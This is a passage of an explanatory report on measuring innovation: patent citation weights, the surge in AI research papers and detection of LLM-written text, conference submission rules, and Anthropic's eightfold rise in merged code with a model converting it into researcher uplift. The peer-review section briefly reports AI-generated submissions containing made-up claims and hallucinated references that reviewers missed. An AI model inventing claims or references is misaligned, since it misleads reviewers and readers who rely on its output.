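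Trajtenberg also tested whether the tenth citation to a patent indicates more value than the first. He replaced each C with C raised to a power and looked for the power that gave the highest correlation. The best power was 1.3 for the gain per buyer, which raised the correlation to 0.81, and 1.1 for the total gain. Since both powers exceed one, a patent with twice as many citations seems to be more than twice as valuable.

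An invented example shows how much the choice of weight can matter. Suppose that a firm applies for three patents in one year and six in the next:

| | Citations to each patent | Plain count | Weighted count | Weighted count, power of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 14, 3, 0 | 3 | 20 | 38.1 |
| Second year | 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 6 | 10 | 10.5 |

The firm's output doubled by the plain count but halved by the weighted count, and it fell by almost three-quarters with the power of 1.3. One patent accounts for nearly all of the difference.

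The study is better evidence against plain counts than for any particular weight. It compares only ten annual figures, and two of those years, 1974 and 1976, account for about two-thirds of the gains per buyer. Both the gains and the citations are concentrated in the early years, so almost any index that falls over time would correlate well with the gains. A declining straight line has a correlation of 0.69 with the gain per buyer, as high as that of the weighted count before Trajtenberg adjusted the power. The line does worse on the total gain, with a correlation of 0.56. Trajtenberg showed that having more time to attract citations does not fully explain the early patents' lead, but this does not rule out other influences that were strongest at the start. He also chose the powers using the same ten years on which he tested them.

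### Citations and stock market value

A later study had far more data. Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg (2005), in *Market value and patent citations*, matched over half a million patents to publicly traded US manufacturers and asked whether investors paid more for firms whose patents later attracted more citations. Their measure of success was Tobin's q, which is the market value of a firm divided by the book value of its physical assets. They estimated the equation

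log q = a + log(1 + b₁ × R/A + b₂ × P/R + b₃ × C/P)

where A is the firm's physical assets, R its accumulated research spending, P its accumulated patents and C the citations to those patents. The term a is an average for the year. The three ratios show how much the firm invested in research, how many patents it got for the money, and how often later patents cited them. Each can therefore add information that the previous ones lack.

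All three ratios mattered. One more citation per patent was associated with a market value about 3% higher. That is a large effect, but a firm would find it hard to gain one more citation for every patent it owned, since the average patent received only a little over three. The premium was concentrated among firms with the most citations per patent. Firms with 5 or 6 citations per patent were worth no more than firms with fewer, while firms with 7 to 10 were worth 10% more than their research spending and patents would predict. The premium was 35% for firms with 11 to 20 citations per patent and 54% for firms with more than 20.

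The link was strong in pharmaceuticals and weak in computing and communications. This fits the difference between discrete and complex products. Firms that make complex products trade whole collections of patents, so the number of patents matters more than the quality of each.

Accumulated research spending still predicted market value better than either patents or citations did. Hall and colleagues also did not control for permanent differences between firms, partly because one of those differences is research intensity, which changes slowly. Their estimates are therefore more informative about which firms are valuable than about when a given firm becomes more valuable. The earlier work on patents and research spending had the same limitation.

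Company averages can hide what happens to individual patents. *Citation Frequency and the Value of Patented Inventions* (1999) uses estimates of the economic value of 964 inventions made in the United States and Germany, all with German patents that ran to their full term in 1995. The more valuable inventions tended to have more citations. According to Hall and colleagues, one citation implied an average value of about $1 million. That figure should not be applied to patents in general, because the sample includes only patents that their owners considered worth renewing to full term.

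### Recent patents and changing habits

Citations can keep arriving for 50 years, so a count made today favours older patents. Hall and colleagues corrected for this by estimating how citations are normally spread over the 30 years after a grant:

estimated lifetime citations = citations so far / share normally received by that age

If patents normally receive 20% of their citations in the first three years, a three-year-old patent with four citations is estimated to receive 20 in total. This correction magnifies chance variation, since one more citation would raise the estimate to 25. It also gives every patent without citations an estimate of zero, although some will be cited later. The estimates become fairly reliable only when the data cover most of the third to tenth years after the grant. Hall and colleagues therefore based their main results on 1979–1988, although their data ran to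 the mid-1990s. They warned that citations would never be usable for judging very recent inventions.

Share prices reflected citations that patents had not yet received. They responded about four times as strongly to future citations that could not have been predicted from a patent's record so far as to those that could. This makes citation weights more credible, because investors and later inventors apparently recognised the same inventions as important. But it also means that researchers get much of the information in citations long after people close to the firm have acted on it.

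The correction assumes that citations arrive at the same pace for patents of every period, but the average patent of the 1990s cited more earlier patents than its predecessors had, so each citation meant less. Citing habits also differ between technologies. In a separate 2001 paper, Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg described two ways to adjust for these differences. The simpler is to divide a patent's citations by the average for patents from the same year and field. A patent with 12 citations where the average is 6 then has the same weight as one with 4 where the average is 2.

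This makes comparisons within a year and field fairer, but it sets every year's average to one, so the weighted figures cannot show whether inventions have become better or worse on average. The alternative is a statistical model that estimates separate effects for the age of the cited patent, its field and the year of the citing patent. The model can preserve a real change in quality, but only if some other part of the citation pattern, such as the pace at which citations arrive, has stayed the same. Neither approach has fully solved the problem, and the biases that Lerner and Seru found in firms' patent counts also affect the firms' citation counts.

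### Other reasons for a citation

*Patent Citation Data in Social Science Research* groups the pitfalls of citation data under four headings: differences between patent offices, differences between periods and technologies, the influence of examiners, and applicants' strategies. The last two can make it unclear what a citation means. When Adam Jaffe, Manuel Trajtenberg and Michael Fogarty surveyed inventors in 2000, about half of the citations did not seem to reflect any flow of knowledge between the inventions, and only a quarter indicated a strong connection.

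Many inventors had probably never seen the patents their own patents cited. In 2001 the US patent office began marking the citations that examiners had added. Juan Alcácer and Michelle Gittelman used the new data in *Patent Citations as a Measure of Knowledge Flows* (2006) and found that examiners had inserted about two-thirds of the citations on the average patent, and all of the citations on 40% of patents.

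Citations added by examiners are a serious problem for anyone who uses citations to trace who learned from whom, but they are less of a problem when citations are used to measure value. If examiners keep finding new applications close to an old patent, other firms must be spending money in the same area, whether or not they have read it. Examiners also have less reason than applicants to favor a particular company. However, the count depends on how thoroughly examiners search, which can change with their workload and tools.

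Applicants distort citation counts in a different way. They risk losing in court if they withhold a relevant patent, but risk almost nothing by listing an irrelevant one. In *Patent Citations Reexamined* (2020), Jeffrey Kuhn, Kenneth Younge and Alan Marco showed that a small minority of applications had come to generate a large majority of citations, and that citing and cited patents had become less similar in technology. In the invented example above, if 10 of the 14 citations to the best patent came from a single company that attached the same long list to ten related applications, removing them would cut the first year's weighted count from 20 to 10 and eliminate its lead over the second year. A researcher can reduce the distortion by counting each citing company once or by leaving out applications with extremely long lists, but any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary.

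Companies also cite their own patents, and a firm with many patents will do so more often even by chance. But dropping these self-citations altogether could lose useful information. Hall and colleagues found that they went with a larger rise in market value than citations from outsiders, perhaps because they show that a firm is building on its own lead. The advantage shrank as the firm's patent collection grew and had vanished by about 1,000 patents.

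Citations can understate the value of the most lucrative patents, where weighting matters most. *Patent Value and Citations* (2013), by David Abrams, Ufuk Akcigit and Jillian Grennan, used data on the revenue from individual patents owned by firms that make their money from licensing. It reported that citations rose with revenue up to a point and then fell. The paper suggested that some patents earn so much because they deter competitors, which also means that fewer competitors produce follow-up inventions that cite them.

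This finding seems to contradict the 54% premium for firms with the most citations. The two results can both hold, because the finding concerns licensing revenue from single patents, while the premium concerns a company's average patent. Patents held by licensing firms may also be unusual. Even so, the finding undermines the assumption that more citations always mean more value, and therefore the practice of raising citation counts to a power above one.

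### Weights from share prices and text

Some newer weights do not use citations. One uses the change in the owner's share price in the few days after the patent is granted, so it is available almost at once and is already in dollars. But share prices also move for many other reasons. Griliches had estimated that news about a firm's newly patented inventions accounts for only about 1% of the yearly variation in its market value. A window of a few days excludes most of the unrelated news but not all of it, so economists separate patent values from random price movements by making assumptions about how each is distributed. The resulting values are extremely unequal, as the renewal data would suggest. The method works only for companies with traded shares, and if a company receives several patents on the same day, the price change reflects only their combined value.

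Another approach compares the wording of patents. Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, treat a patent as significant if its text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. The method works even for old patents that list no citations, and it does not depend on what an examiner or lawyer chose to cite. The resulting scores predict later citations and correlate strongly with market value. Like citation counts, though, they can't be calculated until later patents exist, and they can mislead if a field's language changes faster than its technology.

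### Choosing what to check a weight against

In 1988 *The New York Times* and *Time* reported that Japan was overtaking the United States in innovation, on the grounds that Japanese patents received more citations. Trajtenberg replied that a higher citation rate could not prove anything by itself, because nobody had yet shown that citations tracked value. His scanner study was possible only because he had already estimated the gains to buyers without using citations.

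What a citation weight can be used for also depends on the independent measure it was checked against. Trajtenberg checked citations against the benefit to scanner buyers, whereas Hall and colleagues checked them against the value of firms to investors. A patent that only keeps a competitor out of the market can raise a firm's value without benefiting buyers. Citing habits have also changed so much since the 1980s that a successful check on patents from that decade is weak evidence about citations made today.

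Any method of weighting the code that AI systems write would have to meet the same requirement. Weighting code by how often later work reuses it would be a guess until someone valued a sample of code changes in another way and compared the two, even if it seems as reasonable as counting citations did in 1988. Researchers would also have to repeat the comparison if AI systems changed how programmers reuse code.

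## Counting AI research papers

The number of AI research papers has risen enormously. One would expect such a rise if AI systems were taking over a growing share of AI research, which gives paper counts much the same appeal as patent counts. But the number of papers can also rise because writing them takes less work, and writing was among the first tasks that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, made easier.

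### The latest counts

Most AI papers first appear on arXiv, a website where researchers post their work before peer review. ArXiv received 9,869 submissions across all fields in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to its own figures in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Monthly submissions roughly doubled over the first eight years, then roughly doubled again in the next two. They reached another record of 42,152 in October, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026).

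The number of AI papers has grown faster than the number in other fields. Avasthi (2026) reports that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category rose more than sixfold in the same two years. The company MoClaw counted 17,635 papers in 2018 and 114,888 in 2025 across that category and the ones for machine learning and language processing. The artificial intelligence category alone grew thirteenfold over that period. Authors choose the category themselves, so some of its faster growth may come from changes in how they label their work.

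The field's three main conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, where reviewers usually accept between a fifth and a third of submissions.

| Conference | Earlier submissions | Latest submissions |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS (main programme) | 9,467 (2020) | 21,575 (2025) |
| ICML | about 12,100 (2025) | 24,661 (2026) |
| ICLR | 19,797 (2026) | about 60,000 (2027) |

The NeurIPS figures come from NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The latest ICML figure comes from Voss's *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails* (2026), and the earlier ICLR figure comes from *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm*, a forum post by root. Authors submit to ICLR in the autumn before the meeting, so its two figures are for late 2025 and late 2026.

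The figure of 60,000 submissions to ICLR 2027 is unofficial. Hiemstra (2026) gave it while sharing a post by the AI researcher Denny Zhou, who wrote that the conference had received more submissions than all its previous meetings combined. The final number may be lower because ICLR removes placeholder and duplicate abstracts. Even so, submissions seem to have roughly tripled in a year.

### Why the number is rising

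The number of AI research papers depends on how much research people and AI systems do, what share of their findings they write up, and how many papers they publish per finding.

AI research has certainly increased, but much of the increase comes from people. ICLR points out in *Submission policies for ICLR 2027* that much of the field's growth came before AI tools could play a substantial part in research. Automation therefore isn't needed to explain the rise in NeurIPS submissions since 2020.

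Faster writing raises the second factor. Researchers accumulate small or inconclusive results that nobody considers worth a week of drafting. When drafting takes an afternoon, researchers write these results up as papers. Semiconductor firms similarly patented inventions they already had once patents became more valuable to them.

The third factor also seems to have increased. Gault (2026) quotes arXiv's complaint about "thin papers of narrow scope" and salami papers, in which researchers split one study into several articles. Nobody has measured how much of the growth comes from this splitting.

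Conference submission counts can also include the same paper more than once, because authors resubmit rejected papers elsewhere. If every submission had a one in four chance of acceptance and nobody gave up, the average paper would need four submissions. If the chance fell to one in five, it would need five, and total submissions would rise by 25% even if researchers wrote no more papers than before. A rise in submissions that lowers acceptance rates can therefore lead to still more submissions.

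*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) looked beyond the number of papers to changes in vocabulary, the range of topics within disciplines and the links between papers. It found that the systemic effect of LLMs on research was still limited. This only weakly supports the idea that AI has changed writing more than research, because AI could double the speed of research on the same topics while barely changing these measures.

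### Detecting AI-written text

Researchers can estimate how much text LLMs have written from changes in the frequency of words. For any word,

frequency now = α × frequency in LLM text + (1 − α) × frequency in human text

where α is the share of text that LLMs have written or modified. Suppose that a word appears in 0.1% of human abstracts and 3% of LLM-written ones. If it now appears in 0.7% of all abstracts, α is (0.7 − 0.1) / (3 − 0.1), or about 21%. Real studies combine many words.

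*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact* (2025) applied this approach to 1,121,912 papers from January 2020 to September 2024. Computer science had the highest estimated share and the fastest growth, while mathematics had a much lower share. A version of the study in *Nature Human Behaviour* put the share in computer science at up to 22%. Estimates were also higher for shorter papers, crowded research areas and first authors who posted papers more often. This is consistent with LLMs helping people produce more and thinner papers, but authors with many papers to write may also have more reason to use an LLM.

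The method depends on knowing how LLMs write, and that changes with each new model. If newer models used the word in the example in only 1% of abstracts, the true share would be 67%, but a researcher who assumed the old model's rate would still report 21%. Authors can also edit out the telltale words or start using them in their own writing.

*LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Antoniak, 2026) used two detection methods to compare review articles, which summarise earlier work, with other papers on arXiv. LLM-generated text had increased in both groups. It was more common in reviews, but reviews are a small share of all papers, so there were almost six times as many LLM-generated non-review papers as LLM-generated reviews. This matters because arXiv had restricted computer science reviews on the grounds that LLMs were producing so many of them.

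Even a perfect detector of LLM-written text would measure the automation of writing, not of research. The amount of detected text could rise simply because researchers use LLMs to polish the abstracts of studies they did entirely themselves. It could also stay flat while AI agents design and run much of the research, if people still write the papers.

### Do LLMs make researchers more productive?

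The largest study of this question is *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). It covers 2.1 million papers posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law). To train a detector of LLM-written text, the researchers had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, rewrite abstracts from before 2023. They treated an author as an LLM adopter from the month of their first flagged paper, and compared the author's output before and after that month with the output of similar authors who had not adopted LLMs.

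LLM adopters' output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN. The gains were larger for authors who found it harder to write in English. Among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, they ranged from 43.0% on arXiv to 89.3% on bioRxiv. Among researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, they ranged from 23.7% on arXiv to 46.2% on SSRN. This gap suggests that a good part of the increase came from LLMs making writing easier, since there would be no obvious reason for it if they had mainly helped with ideas or analysis.

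The estimates may also be too high. Authors who write more papers give the detector more chances to flag one by mistake. If it wrongly flagged 5% of human-written papers, it would flag at least one paper by 5% of authors with a single paper and 40% of those with ten. Authors may also have adopted LLMs just when they had many papers to finish. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not establish cause and that productivity may affect when authors adopt LLMs. They also excluded the core AI fields from this estimate because rapid growth there would have been hard to separate from the effect of LLMs. The 36.2% estimate therefore does not measure the effect on AI researchers, and it reflects models that are now several generations old.

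The study also found that, among papers written without LLMs, those with more complex prose (longer sentences and words) were more likely to be published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. Among LLM-assisted papers, the relationship was reversed. The same pattern appeared in reviewers' scores for all 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024. Complex prose had stopped being a sign of good research, which makes any quality weight based on a paper's text less reliable. This does not mean that LLM-assisted papers were worse on average.

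### AI-generated papers in peer review

The best-known early test of a paper produced almost entirely by AI took place in 2025, when the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers to an ICLR workshop with the organisers' consent. Its system, The AI Scientist-v2, had proposed the hypotheses, written and run the code for the experiments, and drafted the papers. Reviewers gave one paper scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed beforehand. That paper reported that a method for improving neural networks did not help.

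People chose the broad topic and picked the three papers from a larger set. Workshops also accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conferences, and Sakana itself judged that none of the three met the standard of the main ICLR conference. AI systems have improved so much since then that the result is a poor guide to what they can do now, but it is still useful as an example of how little a single acceptance proves.

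Counts of accepted papers are unreliable partly because acceptance depends on chance. In 2021, NeurIPS had two independent committees review the same set of papers, and each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If each paper has an independent 30% chance of acceptance, submitting three papers gives a 66% chance of at least one acceptance, and submitting ten gives a 97% chance. Because an AI system can produce papers at low cost, people can submit more of them, and the number accepted can rise even if the papers do not get better.

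Reviewers also miss serious faults. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports that the detection company GPTZero found more than 50 claims made up by AI in submissions to ICLR 2026, and that several reviewers had overlooked them. An editor at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) asked to discuss ten submissions with their authors. TMLR reports that most of the authors could not answer basic or technical questions about their papers. The journal was already about to reject these papers without review, so they are not a fair sample, but they show that a paper can be produced without anyone understanding it.

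Reviewers increasingly use AI too. Pangram Labs, another detection company, estimated that LLMs wrote about 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews in full, compared with about 1% of the papers. In 2026, ICML tested the effect of LLM use by randomly assigning some reviewers to a policy that banned LLMs and others to one that allowed limited use. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that the policy had almost no effect on scores or decisions. But in an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using an LLM. The experiment compared two policies that many reviewers ignored, so it can't show what happens when AI writes the whole review.

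AI reviews are also an unstable measure. Voss describes a University of Auckland study that had models score ICLR papers ten times each. The most consistent model gave the same score every time for only 56.5% of papers.

### How rules change the count

In October 2026 arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month and three active submissions at a time. In late 2025 it had already stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers unless they had passed peer review, and in January 2026 it began to require new authors to be endorsed by an established one. Authors who submit unchecked LLM output now also risk a year's suspension, and CERN Courier (2026) lists invented references among the grounds.

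Any of these rules could change the trend in paper counts without a change in research. Avasthi objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time volunteer moderators have. Patent grants in the 1970s had a similar problem because they rose and fell with the number of examiners. So far the cap has had little visible effect on the total. Submissions were 4% higher in October than in September, or 1% higher in daily average because October is a day longer. One reason may be that the cap applies only to the submitter, so co-authors can take turns, as telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to do. But one month is too short to judge the cap's effect, and nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it.

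ICLR introduced two limits for its 2027 meeting. No author may appear on more than 20 submissions, and authors without a record in the field may submit only one paper unless a co-author is a qualified reviewer. Fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded the first limit the year before. The second limit would have put at most 8% of ICLR 2026 submissions at risk, since about 20% had no author on the list of reviewers and about 40% of those came from people with several such papers. ICLR acknowledges that newcomers could avoid this limit by adding a qualified colleague who did none of the work. That would also make authorship a worse guide to who did the research.

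Theoretical computer science has had a similar surge. STOC, one of its leading conferences, limited each author to five submissions for 2027, made submissions public under their authors' names and required a video in which an author explains the work. In a statement on the rules, its programme committee said that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The public list nevertheless showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, up from about 800 in each of the two previous editions. The rules presumably discouraged some authors, so the doubling may understate how much AI has increased the supply of papers. The count does not show how many of the papers contain a new result.

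Counting only accepted papers would avoid some of the flood of papers, but organisers decide roughly what share to accept, and they change the grounds for rejection. For its 2026 meeting, ICLR (2026) rejected every paper with a confirmed hallucinated reference, after at least three people checked it. NeurIPS required submissions to its 2026 position paper track to be substantially written by people, and asked for evidence of compliance for 123 submissions (12.7%). Anyone comparing 2025 with 2026 would need to know about both rules.

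### Findings that companies keep secret

Counting papers can also understate how much research is being done, because leading AI companies have commercial reasons to keep their best methods secret. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training method and data from the model's 2023 technical report, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish and had introduced a six-month embargo on strategically important papers about generative AI. The average score in the *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which rates companies on what they disclose about their models, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, although the index's questions and the set of companies had changed.

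None of this measures how much companies publish for each finding they make. Estimating that would require something like the surveys that asked firms what share of their inventions they patented, and AI companies have released nothing comparable. Counting papers with a company's name on them is a poor substitute, because a company can publish many minor papers while it withholds the important ones. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found in a 2023 article in *Science* that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with an industry co-author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020, but that period ended before the recent turn towards secrecy.

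The number of papers could fall even as automation speeds up research. Suppose that a company makes 100 findings a year and publishes 40 of them. Automation then doubles its findings to 200, but each is now worth more to competitors, so the company publishes only 10% of them, and its count falls from 40 papers to 20.

The bias is also worse than the one Griliches described for patents, where firms gave up protecting their least valuable inventions first. A company that fears its competitors withholds its most valuable findings, which makes the average published paper less valuable. The companies with the most advanced AI systems probably have the most to hide, so the papers counted would come mainly from universities and companies that release their models openly. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the training method of its R1 model in 2025, for example. A rise in papers may therefore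 reflect the spread of AI tools among these groups more than automation at the companies where it matters most.

### Can better weights rescue the count?

Citation weights are least reliable when AI writes the citing papers. Doubling the number of papers roughly doubles the number of citations, and a group that can generate papers easily can also generate citations to its own work. AI also changes which papers get cited. Kusumegi and colleagues found that after authors adopted LLMs, they became 11.9% more likely to cite books and cited works that were on average 0.379 years younger. These shifts may be improvements, but they change a paper's citation count for reasons unrelated to its merit. According to AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026), the team counted only citations it could confirm as real, so the study does not cover invented references.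 Dividing a paper's citations by the average for its year and field would correct for the greater number of citations but not for the change in which papers receive them. Citations also accumulate too slowly to judge recent papers. AI-written reviews add an indirect error, since a careless review can let a weak paper into a conference, where other researchers are more likely to notice and cite it.

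Disclosure is a more direct indicator, because authors report what AI did. In 2026, ICLR required authors to disclose any use of an LLM, and arXiv has a similar policy. But a simple yes covers both corrected grammar and a fully automated experiment, and the rules keep changing. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, banned LLM-generated text in 2026 but allows it for 2027 if authors disclose it (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*). Since disclosing such text in 2026 would have meant admitting to breaking the rules, a jump in disclosures in 2027 would be weak evidence that its use had increased. The ICML survey suggests that many people break such rules quietly. Reviews and citations by AI do not distort disclosures, but reviewers have no reliable way to check what authors disclose. Disclosures would be more useful if authors stated separately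 whether AI had chosen the idea, run the experiments or written the text, and if auditors compared a random sample of these statements with the projects' records.

Replication, in which someone else repeats an experiment to see whether the result holds, does not depend on what reviewers or later authors write. An AI system can do much of the work, provided that the original authors did not tune the paper to satisfy that system. But replication is laborious and expensive. PaperBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of whether AI agents can replicate research, needed 8,316 grading criteria for 20 ICML papers, and outsiders cannot afford to repeat the largest training runs. Replication also establishes only that a result is correct, so thousands of correct but trivial findings would pass.

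The remaining option is to count findings that developers later use in important AI models. This comes closest to Trajtenberg's test of patents against the benefit to scanner buyers, because a developer who adopts a bad method gets a worse model. AI-written citations and reviews can affect this count only by changing which papers developers notice. But the count depends on developers disclosing what they adopted, and the companies that hide their findings also hide their training methods. The technical reports of openly released models offer a partial record. A researcher could take a random sample of papers from each year, check how many had contributed a method to such a model within two years, and ask their authors how much of the work AI had done. The sample would have to be large, since very few papers influence any major model, and it would still miss any findings that companies never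 publish.

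## Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code

Merged code is code that an organisation has accepted into its shared codebase. It has one clear advantage over papers as an indicator, because AI companies keep producing code when they stop publishing. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as they had in 2024. A month later Kwa argued from this figure that the company's researchers were probably getting more than twofold uplift, even if AI helped them only with code.

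### What Anthropic counted

*When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company merged. In the second quarter of 2026, engineers merged eight times as many lines per day as in 2024.

The 80% is Claude's share of the lines of code merged into production, meaning the code that the company's products and systems run on. A line counts as Claude's if Anthropic's software can trace it to Claude. The company considers the figure conservative, because the tracing misses some of Claude's code and the lines not credited to Claude include files that ordinary programs generated. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

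The eightfold rise is in lines of merged code per contributor. Kwa points out that Anthropic's chart counts anyone who has authored code in the past twelve months as an active contributor, and that the figure is a mean, although the essay refers to "the typical engineer". The mean could have risen much more than the typical engineer's output. If ten engineers started with equal output, and nine doubled theirs while the tenth produced 62 times as much as before, the mean would rise eightfold.

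The essay also gives two different baselines, 2021–2025 in one passage and 2024 in another. Lines per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, so any baseline within those years gives about the same result. Output began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it. It reached 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026.

Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity, not quality, and that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In a staff survey that March, the median respondent estimated a fourfold gain in output. The company also says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write, which removes the most obvious reason to pad the count.

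If output per engineer rose eightfold and up to 20% of it was not traced to Claude, the untraced lines alone came to as much as 1.6 times an engineer's entire output in 2024. People were probably not typing more code than before, and one employee quoted in the essay had not written any for about five months. Much of the untraced code must therefore have come from Claude or from automatic generators, so the 80% figure probably understates how much of the typing people have given up.

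### Commits on GitHub

Anthropic's essay presents the rise as part of a wider surge on GitHub, the website where programmers store and share most of the world's software. Willison (2026) quotes Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer, who said in early April 2026 that the site had received one billion commits (saved sets of changes to a project) in 2025 and was now getting 275 million a week. At that rate, the total for the year would be about 14 billion. Anthropic repeats Daigle's numbers as current in mid-2026.

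Commits can rise fourteenfold without programming rising as much. Daigle also gave figures for GitHub Actions, a service that runs automatic jobs such as tests when someone changes a project. Its use rose from 1 billion minutes a week in 2025 to 2.1 billion in a week that had not yet ended. If each commit had triggered as much testing as before, the minutes would have risen about as fast as the commits. Many of the new commits may be very small or belong to projects without automatic tests.

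Even the total for 2025 depends on the definition. GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025* calls the same 986 million items "pushes" in its title and "commits" in its text, although one push can upload several commits. *Software Collaboration Hits 5 Billion GitHub Commits* (2026), which WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, prepared with GitHub, counts close to 5 billion for 2025. WIPO adds up the pushes that publicly available projects in each country send and receive, and leaves out unproductive automated activity. A rate of 275 million a week would be a threefold rise from WIPO's total.

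The surge is also recent. By WIPO's count, commits grew by about 19% a year from 2019 to 2025. It's FOSS's *GitHub’s 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends* reports that GitHub's own count of commits grew 25% in 2025, and that merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project has accepted, grew 23%. A 2026 figure for merged pull requests would help show whether the new commits end up in anyone's software.

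### Lines, commits and the AI-written share

Anthropic's two figures and GitHub's measure three different things. An invented example shows how differently they can respond to the same piece of work:

| How an engineer produces one feature | Lines | Commits | AI-written share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types it by hand | 200 | 1 | 0% |
| Has an agent write it and save after each step | 200 | 10 | 100% |
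| Has an agent write a longer version, rewrites 60 lines and merges everything as one commit | 360 | 1 | 83% of lines, 100% of commits |

The number of lines used to build the same feature depends on the tool's style, including how many comments and tests it adds, and on whether the count includes moved or automatically generated files. The number of commits depends mostly on habit. It rises when agents commit after every step and falls when teams combine each change into a single commit before merging.

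The measured share of AI-written code depends on how code is attributed to AI. In February 2026, METR (2026) estimated that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote about 4% of GitHub commits. Such a count relies on the signature that the agent adds to its commits by default, so it misses code that people copy from a chat window or commit with the signature turned off. It also misses code written with competitors' products. The 4% and Anthropic's 80% differ in whose code they cover, the unit counted and how AI-written code is detected.

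Which code is counted matters just as much. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and that autumn he said this had come true at Anthropic. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, disagreed in an October 2025 post, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which estimated that AI wrote about half of the merged lines across the company. Some teams had reached 90%, and the company-wide share would be closer to 90% if it included every useful script that someone ran once and threw away. Redwood Research said that even a true 90% might make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce.

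### Kwa's argument

Economists have a model for converting the rise in lines of code into uplift, but they have none for the AI-written share. Kwa starts by assuming that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, that AI has sped up nothing else, and that research output follows the Cobb-Douglas function. Under these assumptions, if code output rises by a factor of M, the uplift is M^0.5, so an eightfold rise gives an uplift of about 2.83.

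An estimate that starts from coding speed gives a very different answer if the elasticity of substitution σ is not one. The same worry arises here, but Kwa's main insight is that the amount of code produced is a much better starting point than coding speed.

The reason is that researchers respond to a faster tool by changing how they spend their time. If g is the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding, then

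M = g × (share of time spent coding now / share before AI)

If researchers divide their time in whatever way gives the most research, this becomes

M = g^σ × U^(1−σ)

where U is the uplift. Setting M to eight and choosing a value of σ determines both g and U. Kwa's results are as follows:

| σ | Coding speed-up (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
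| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

Changing σ has two effects that nearly cancel. When σ is low, extra code is worth little without more thinking to go with it, so researchers move their time away from coding. They could then have produced eight times as much code only if AI sped up coding enormously, which would free many hours for other work. When σ is high, code can replace other work, so researchers spend most of their time coding. A modest speed-up is then enough to explain the eightfold rise, but each extra line is worth more.

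The cancellation is this close only because of the number eight. Near σ = 1, with β as the share of time that coding took before AI,

change in ln U ≈ β(1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

The part in square brackets is zero when M is e², or about 7.4. When M is 8, it is only 0.08, so changing σ by 1 moves the uplift by about 2%.

The model also rules out strict complements, the case in which Amdahl's law holds. If researchers had spent half their time coding, even instant coding would only let them double their other work, and code would double too because it must keep pace with that work. An eightfold rise would be possible only if coding had taken at least 87.5% of their time. Kwa goes further and rejects any σ below 0.5, arguing that Anthropic's staff surely spend more than 17% of their time on code and that AI has not made them 23 times as fast at it.

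The uplift depends heavily on β, so the result's insensitivity to σ can make it look firmer than it is. Kwa set β to one half, roughly the median of the answers people gave. If coding took 60% of the time, the Cobb-Douglas uplift would be 3.5, and if it took a third, the uplift would be exactly two. Anthropic could settle the value of β with records of how its researchers spent their time in 2024.

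Kwa also tried a version in which AI speeds up routine code more than high-stakes code, where mistakes have serious consequences. Suppose researchers used to divide their coding time equally between the two. To produce an eightfold rise overall, AI might speed up routine code by a factor of 22.6 and high-stakes code by only 2.8. The amount of routine code would rise about twelvefold and that of high-stakes code about fourfold. Because each kind of code depends on the other, the total value of the code would rise only about sixfold, and the uplift would be 2.49. Across the divisions Kwa finds plausible, the uplift lies between 2.33 and 2.66.

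### Wordy code and barely useful code

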